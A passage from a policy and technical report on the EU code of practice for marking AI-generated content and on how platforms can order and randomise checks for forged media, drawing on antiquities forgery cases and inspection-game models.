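The particular techniques are set out in a code of practice rather than in the law itself. The code was published on June 10 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. Signing gives a company a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, but under the Omnibus it creates no legal presumption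 that the company has complied.

### Two layers of marking

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the premise that no single technique currently meets all the legal requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore normally use two:

| Technique | Images, audio and video | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Not possible |
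| Hidden watermark | Required | Required, except for very short text |
| Fingerprints or logs of output | Optional, not enough alone | Optional, not enough alone |
| Forensic detection without a mark | Optional | Optional |

Text in a file that can carry metadata, such as a PDF, needs both layers. The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, though it states that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. A company can replace the two layers with another method if it can prove that the method works at least as well.

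The marks are supposed to survive cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also assess deliberate removal and copying of marks. The feasibility qualification matters a great deal for text, since paraphrasing erased most of the text watermarks in the experiments described earlier. The code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies can rely on internal benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Two signatories could therefore both meet the code's requirements with watermarks of very different strength.

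The code also doesn't ensure that marks survive from the generator to the viewer. Signatories must try to preserve metadata already in the files that people give their AI systems, but the code only encourages those that run platforms or search engines to preserve it there. If platforms don't, the metadata, which is the first layer of marking, will often be lost at upload.

### Who gets the detectors

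Every signatory must provide a free means of detecting each kind of mark it uses. This can be a public specification, software or an online service. If the general public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. However, companies may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable. OpenAI's restrictions on its textGrain detector fit this exception.

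Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and regulators must have free access without a limit on the number of checks. Online platforms are not on that list, and the code also encourages companies to limit queries as a defense against attacks, so the platform with 100,000 files could still face limits on bulk checks.

Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of a detection result, with a hash that ties it to the file. This would help an editor show which file someone had tested. But a seller of fakes might present a signed "not detected" result as proof of authenticity, much as dealers used thermoluminescence certificates. The signature would be valid, although a generator that doesn't mark its output could have made the file.

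Because many companies run separate detectors, someone checking a file of unknown origin might have to try them all. If 50 detectors each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and erred independently, about 4.9% of genuine files would trigger at least one. On the platform, that would be about 4,800 wrongly flagged files, more than twice the number of fakes.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can do this through a common system for sending queries, a shared detector, or a public "signpost" in each file that identifies the right detector. Bontcheva and colleagues present this mainly as a way to reduce costs and make checking easier, but a signpost could also prevent many false flags that a shared system would not prevent if it queried every detector.

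### How the Commission's study rates the techniques

Before the experts finished the code, the Commission paid for an independent study of marking and detection for images and video. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, divides the techniques into four groups and concludes that none is a complete solution in every context.

Fritz considers signed provenance records among the most secure ways to mark AI content, because forging them is practically infeasible if signers protect their keys. They also leave image quality unchanged. Ordinary metadata labels are simpler but less secure, since nothing protects them from editing. The other two groups are watermarks and detection based on traces that generators leave. He calls such detection "fingerprinting and passive detection", which is confusing because Microsoft and the EU code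 use "fingerprint" for a code computed from a particular file.

Fritz shares several of the criticisms of C2PA described earlier, including that its signatures can protect false statements, and adds that its design is complicated. He points to a simpler alternative, SEAL, which publishes the keys for checking signatures through the internet's domain name system. SEAL could reduce dependence on particular companies, but it would not ensure that a signer's statements are true either.

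### Reactions to the marking rules

The rules have already affected people outside Europe. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the code and applied its marking everywhere. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected some people's complaints that watermarks would make AI writing worse, and Google's user ratings for Gemini did not support those complaints either.

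Ball (2026) makes a more serious objection in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. She calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. She also argues that most people can't access the detectors.

The second complaint is strongest for text, where the code lets companies keep detectors from the public. For images, the code requires public access to detectors, but people still have to suspect a picture before they will check it. Article 50 partly addresses this by requiring those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them clearly. The EU has designed icons for these labels, but someone trying to deceive people is unlikely to add one.

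### Where the two approaches conflict

Microsoft's sequence sets which signal a checker reads first, while the EU rules require companies to create signals and detectors. Those rules only partly provide what the sequence needs. The EU code does not require a watermark to link to a stored manifest, so a company can follow the code without supporting Microsoft's second route to a high-confidence result. The code also encourages companies to record the kind of AI edit they made, but does not require the details that would help viewers recognize a reversal attack.

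The two also differ on what the public should see. The code requires public detectors for image watermarks, and these must show whether each result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Microsoft would hide a watermark result if the image no longer matched its stored record. The EU approach seems better for someone who wants to know whether AI was involved, if the tool explains that the mark does not show how much AI changed. Separate results also let a user notice when a manifest and a watermark conflict, though the code has no rule for which to believe.

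Neither approach binds a forger who runs an unmarked open model on his own computer. The code encourages model developers to build in watermarks, but for open-source releases they need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. A forger can ignore that advice or use an older model. His file will reach the end of Microsoft's sequence with no manifest, watermark or matching fingerprint. Young and colleagues would then rely mainly on AI-based detectors, but Bontcheva and colleagues made such detection optional because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements.

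## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to order checks against an adapting forger

In most of the nine cases, a forgery only had to pass the check whose result people acted on. Better checks often existed, but nobody used them in time.

| Case | What the check reads | Cost | How forgeries pass | What exposed them, or could | Did a pass end the inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | Time since the clay was last fired | About $400 a test | Old clay where the laboratory drills; artificial radiation | X-ray scans, glue tests, more samples | Usually, for a sale |
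| Getty kouros | Style, papers, marble surface | Years of expert work | Unknown, if it is a forgery; nobody has fully reproduced its surface | A postal code exposed the papers; nothing has settled the statue's age | No, the museum kept testing |
| Amarna Princess | Style and ownership history | A few inspections | A carving made to suit a genuine catalogue | Mistakes on another object from the same family | Yes, for over two years |
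| Scroll fragments | Text and handwriting | Scholars' time | New ink on old leather | A microscope; comparison between fragments | Yes, for years |
| Text detectors | Patterns in the words | Very little per text | Rewriting | Drafts, revision histories, wrong facts | Yes, if only flagged texts go further |
| Watermarks | A signal the generator added | Free, with limited queries | Rewriting, rebuilding the image, unmarked generators | Privately held keys, if the mark survives | It shouldn't, since a missing mark proves nothing |
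| Signed records | A signature and the signed statements | Free software | A valid signature on a false statement | A contradictory watermark; a list of revoked certificates | Yes, for anyone who reads only the manifest |
| Forensic examination | Traces in the file, and outside records | Several specialists' time | Noise, compression, unfamiliar languages | The original file; footage from other cameras | Usually, because it comes last |
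| Rules for combining signals | Manifest, watermark and fingerprint | Little, until a person has to look | A trusted signature on a false claim | Reading the watermark even when the manifest is valid | Yes, in Microsoft's sequence |

As the last column shows, the main thing the cases share is that forgeries get through when people treat a passed test as final. This is true of both thermoluminescence tests and text detectors, although they measure entirely different things. The Getty is the main exception. It kept testing the statue after paying for it, and so found its own mistake about the surface.

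The table also shows that a check's cost is a poor guide to whether it will expose a forgery. Looking up postal codes, using a microscope and examining the seller's other goods were all cheap compared with years of laboratory work, and they succeeded largely because the forgers had not prepared for them. A forger who knew that museums looked up postal codes would look them up too, so a cheap check can lose much of its value once forgers know about it.

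### The worked example after forgers adapt

The platform in the earlier example receives 100,000 files, 2,000 of them fake, and sends whatever its detector flags to a $200 examiner. Suppose the forgers learn to swap words for synonyms, which lowers the detector's true-positive rate from 74% to 30% and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes the detector flags | 1,480 | 600 |
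| Genuine files the detector flags | 980 | 980 |
| Fakes the examiner confirms | 1,406 | 570 |
| Fakes missed | 594 | 1,430 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 38% |
| Cost | $493,000 | $317,000 |

The examiner is as good as before but never receives 1,400 of the fakes, so even a perfect examiner would reduce the misses only from 1,430 to 1,400.

The platform can't tell from the flagged files alone whether forgeries have become rarer or harder to detect. It confirms fewer fakes and spends $176,000 less, which could easily look like good news. The falling share of correct flags is an ambiguous warning. If the number of fakes had dropped to 811 and the detector still worked as well as before, it would flag 600 fakes and 992 genuine files, almost exactly what the platform now sees.

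### Examining a random 1% of the cleared files

The platform can tell the difference by sending the examiner a random 1% of the files that the detector did not flag. The examiner finds about 5 fakes among about 975 files before the forgers adapt, and about 13 among about 984 files afterward. Either way, the examiner also mistakes about one genuine file for a fake, and the sample costs a little under $200,000.

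Random sampling is an expensive way to catch fakes. After the forger adapts, each fake found in the sample costs nearly $15,000, compared with about $550 for each one found among the flagged files. A larger sample does not lower the cost per fake. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021), which studies fraud screening, shows that the share of fraud found by random sampling grows in proportion to the share of transactions inspected. Examining 10% of the cleared files would therefore find about 10% of the missed fakes, for almost $2 million.

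The sample is much more useful for noticing that the detector has failed. Counting the one false alarm, the platform should expect about 6 suspected fakes if the detector is working and 14 if it has failed. If the platform investigates whenever the number reaches 12, it will catch a failure about three times out of four, and will investigate a working detector about 2% of the time. Developers can also use the few fakes it finds to retrain the detector, which now misses them.

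*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends random audits even where nobody expects an attack, because they set a probable upper limit on how common attacks are. If the examiner found no fakes in 984 cleared files, the platform could be about 95% confident that it had cleared no more than roughly 300 fakes.

All this depends on an examiner who rarely judges genuine files to be fake. If the examiner's false-positive rate were 2% instead of 0.1%, the sample would produce about 19 false alarms. The platform would see about 24 suspected fakes before adaptation and 33 after it, but even if the detector still worked, chance alone would produce 33 or more about one time in 20. The platform would also have to know the examiner's false-positive rate very precisely, because a rise from 2% to 3% would add about 10 false alarms, more than the 8 or so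 extra fakes that signal the detector's failure.

A second opinion on all 33 suspected fakes would solve much of this problem for $6,600. If the second examiner has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, less than one false alarm would remain on average, and about 12 or 13 of the actual fakes would still be flagged.

### Why unpredictable checks help

This kind of contest is called an inspection game, in which an inspector who can't check everything faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. Researchers have studied these games since the 1960s, when the US government commissioned work on arms-control inspections.

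Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who thinks only about money has no reason to dodge the fare if

probability of a check ≥ fare / fine

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (invented figures), checking 5% of passengers is enough to remove the average gain from fare dodging. Avenhaus says that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, but the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One explanation he offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before their tickets could be checked, so the checks were not really random.

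A similar game shows why a platform should be unpredictable. Suppose it can run only one of two text detectors on each file, and a forger can rewrite a text to pass either detector but not both. He gains $100 if the fake gets through, and loses $300 from closed accounts and missed income if the platform catches it.

| | Platform runs detector A | Platform runs detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Forger prepares for A | Gains $100 | Loses $300 |
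| Forger prepares for B | Loses $300 | Gains $100 |

If the platform always runs detector A, the forger prepares for A and gains $100 every time. If it tosses a coin to choose the detector for each file, he gets through half the time whichever detector he prepares for. He then loses $100 on average (½ × $100 − ½ × $300), so he is better off giving up. The platform spends no more on detection, and it can announce that it tosses a coin as long as he can't find out how the coin landed.

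Security games apply the same reasoning to attackers who watch a target before they act. The defender commits to a random schedule and assumes the attacker will learn the probabilities. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on these games to decide where to put road checkpoints. The probabilities can differ between targets. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain from breaking the rule. For a platform, that would mean being more likely to examine files that are spreading quickly.

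If an inspector has a fixed budget, the other side may be able to count the inspections and tell when none remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who announces the probability of a visit in each period but not whether one will happen. The other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, then breaks them at every opportunity. A platform should therefore keep outsiders from learning that it has used up its examination budget for the month.

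The best evidence from real inspections comes from Chilean fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce, and in 2015 the government sent inspectors to fine vendors who broke the ban. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly gave some groups of markets a predictable inspection schedule and others an unpredictable one, then sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for predictable visits, which was not clearly different from no effect.

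The vendors also adapted to being inspected. Some hid the fish, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected markets were using one of these tricks. Frequent visits seemed to work less well than infrequent ones, perhaps because vendors learned something about the inspectors from each visit, though the difference could be due to chance. A platform has a similar problem if its decisions reveal what it looks for.

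### What it takes to deter a forger

A forger who knows that his file passes the detector only has to worry about the random examination. With a 1% sample and an examiner who recognizes 95% of fakes, his chance of getting caught is 0.95%. That would deter him only if he stood to lose at least 104 times as much by getting caught as he gains by succeeding. Few platforms can threaten a loss that large, and someone who can open a new account for free may lose almost nothing. Random examination is therefore better at revealing that a detector has failed than at deterring forgers.

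In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) analyze the same trade-off for institutions that use software to judge applicants. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of his assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs him another 2. If the lender checks 5% of reports, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so he fakes the report. If it checks 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so he earns the credential.

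Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, adding more only increases the number of honest people wrongly accused. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, whereas someone who counts that harm would choose more checks and milder penalties. This is a good argument against permanent bans based on a single examination. Of the files condemned in the random sample after the forger adapts, about one in 14 would be genuine with the careful examiner, and 19 out of 33 with the 2% error rate.

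### The limits of secrecy

In these models, the platform has to keep the outcome of each draw secret but not the probabilities. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that hiding how often checks happen adds no deterrence in their model, because people respond to the rate they expect, and the model assumes that they don't overestimate it. They acknowledge that secrecy might deter people who especially dislike unknown risks.

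Randomness can even help the forger when there is no penalty for failing. In the game with two detectors, suppose he risks no account or income and can keep uploading the same fake. If the platform tosses a new coin each time, his chance of getting through at least once in five attempts is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same picture, the classifier did worse than a version that used the same noise every time.

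A platform can avoid this problem by using a secret rule to assign each file to a detector, so that the choice is unpredictable between files but the same file always gets the same check. Slightly altered copies would also need to get that check, which the platform could arrange by comparing fingerprints. However, fixing the randomness can make a defense less accurate against attacks. In one of the three defenses that Lucas and colleagues studied, it reduced the share of attacked images classified correctly from 88% to 67%, though rotating among three noise patterns brought the share back to 88%.

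Hiding the detector itself is harder. Restricting access helps, but if a platform removes fakes as soon as it detects them, uploaders can still learn which ones passed. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the error rates, as with Oxford Authentication's undisclosed test for irradiation.

### Where the comparison with antiquities breaks down

A forger of antiquities has to carve or fire another object for each attempt, and a buyer who rejects it may remember him, so a check that stops 99% of forgeries is a serious obstacle. Someone who can produce 100 different versions of a file for almost nothing has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the same check, if each attempt is independent. An error rate measured on single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how a digital check will perform against a persistent forger.

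Several of the antiquities forgers also needed scarce old materials, such as ancient leather or pottery fragments. Investigators could look for the contrast between the old material and the new work. A digital file has no old material, and a copy made today is identical to the original. The nearest equivalent is a trusted timestamp, which can show that a recording existed before anyone had the software to fake it, unless someone has replaced the timestamp.

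Examiners can copy a file without damaging it, so ten specialists can test it at once without drilling out samples, as some tests of antiquities require. A platform can also rerun an improved detector on everything it has stored, including fakes that a forger uploaded before he could adapt to that detector.

The cases also differ greatly in volume. Oxford Authentication tested about 3,000 samples a year, and would have needed 33 years to test 100,000. Dealers in expensive ceramics could send the laboratory every piece that passed their own inspection, but the same policy would cost the platform about $19.5 million for a single batch of files.

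Perhaps the most important difference is that a modern vase sold as ancient is a fake, whereas much AI content is not meant to deceive anyone. Even among the 920 AI items that monitors analyzed during Brazil's election, 366 were not deepfakes. Young and colleagues expect that phones and editing software will eventually introduce some AI alterations into most media, and think it will be hard to tell cosmetic changes from ones that alter the meaning.

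Suppose 20,000 of the platform's 98,000 honest files are harmless AI content, and the detector flags 74% of them because nobody has tried to disguise them. The examiner would then receive about 16,200 files, only 600 of them deceptive fakes, and the cost would rise to more than $3.2 million.

Generators can reduce this burden by marking their own output, a measure with no real parallel in antiquities forgery. If marks survived on 90% of the harmless AI files, the platform could automatically label those files as involving AI and send the examiner fewer than 2,900 files. Watermarks and signed records are useful even if every serious forger avoids them, because they leave the examiner more time for the files that serious forgers submit.

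### An order for the checks

These differences favor reading manifests and watermarks first, though the absence of either is no reason to clear a file. Statistical detectors come next. Young and colleagues see them as a last resort, whereas Erokhin and Komendantova would run small, fast ones on every upload. A platform can reconcile these views by running a detector on every file but using the result only to decide which files need more attention. It will still have to let most files through, but it should treat those decisions as provisional and keep checking random samples of what it lets through.

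Files should also be able to reach the examiner by routes that don't depend on the detector. The platform could refer files that are spreading quickly or that credible people dispute. It could also look at who uploaded them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends this kind of "know your customer" check. Its example is a user of a translation service who appears to live in France but queries several language pairs, none including French. In the Amarna case, the family's other goods provided similar evidence.

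Checking an uploader's other files could recover much of what the platform lost when the forgers adapted. Suppose the 2,000 fakes come from 200 accounts that each upload ten fakes and nothing else. Whenever the examiner confirms a fake, the platform sends the examiner the rest of that account's files. If the detector still has a 30% chance of flagging each fake, independently, the platform will catch about 1,835 of the 2,000 instead of 570, at an extra cost of about $266,000.

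That result is probably too optimistic, because a forger who has learned to pass the detector once can usually do it again. If the detector flagged every fake from careless accounts and none from skillful ones, checking each account's other files would find nothing new. A forger could also open a separate account for every file, but that would add work each time, and platforms can make new accounts harder to open.
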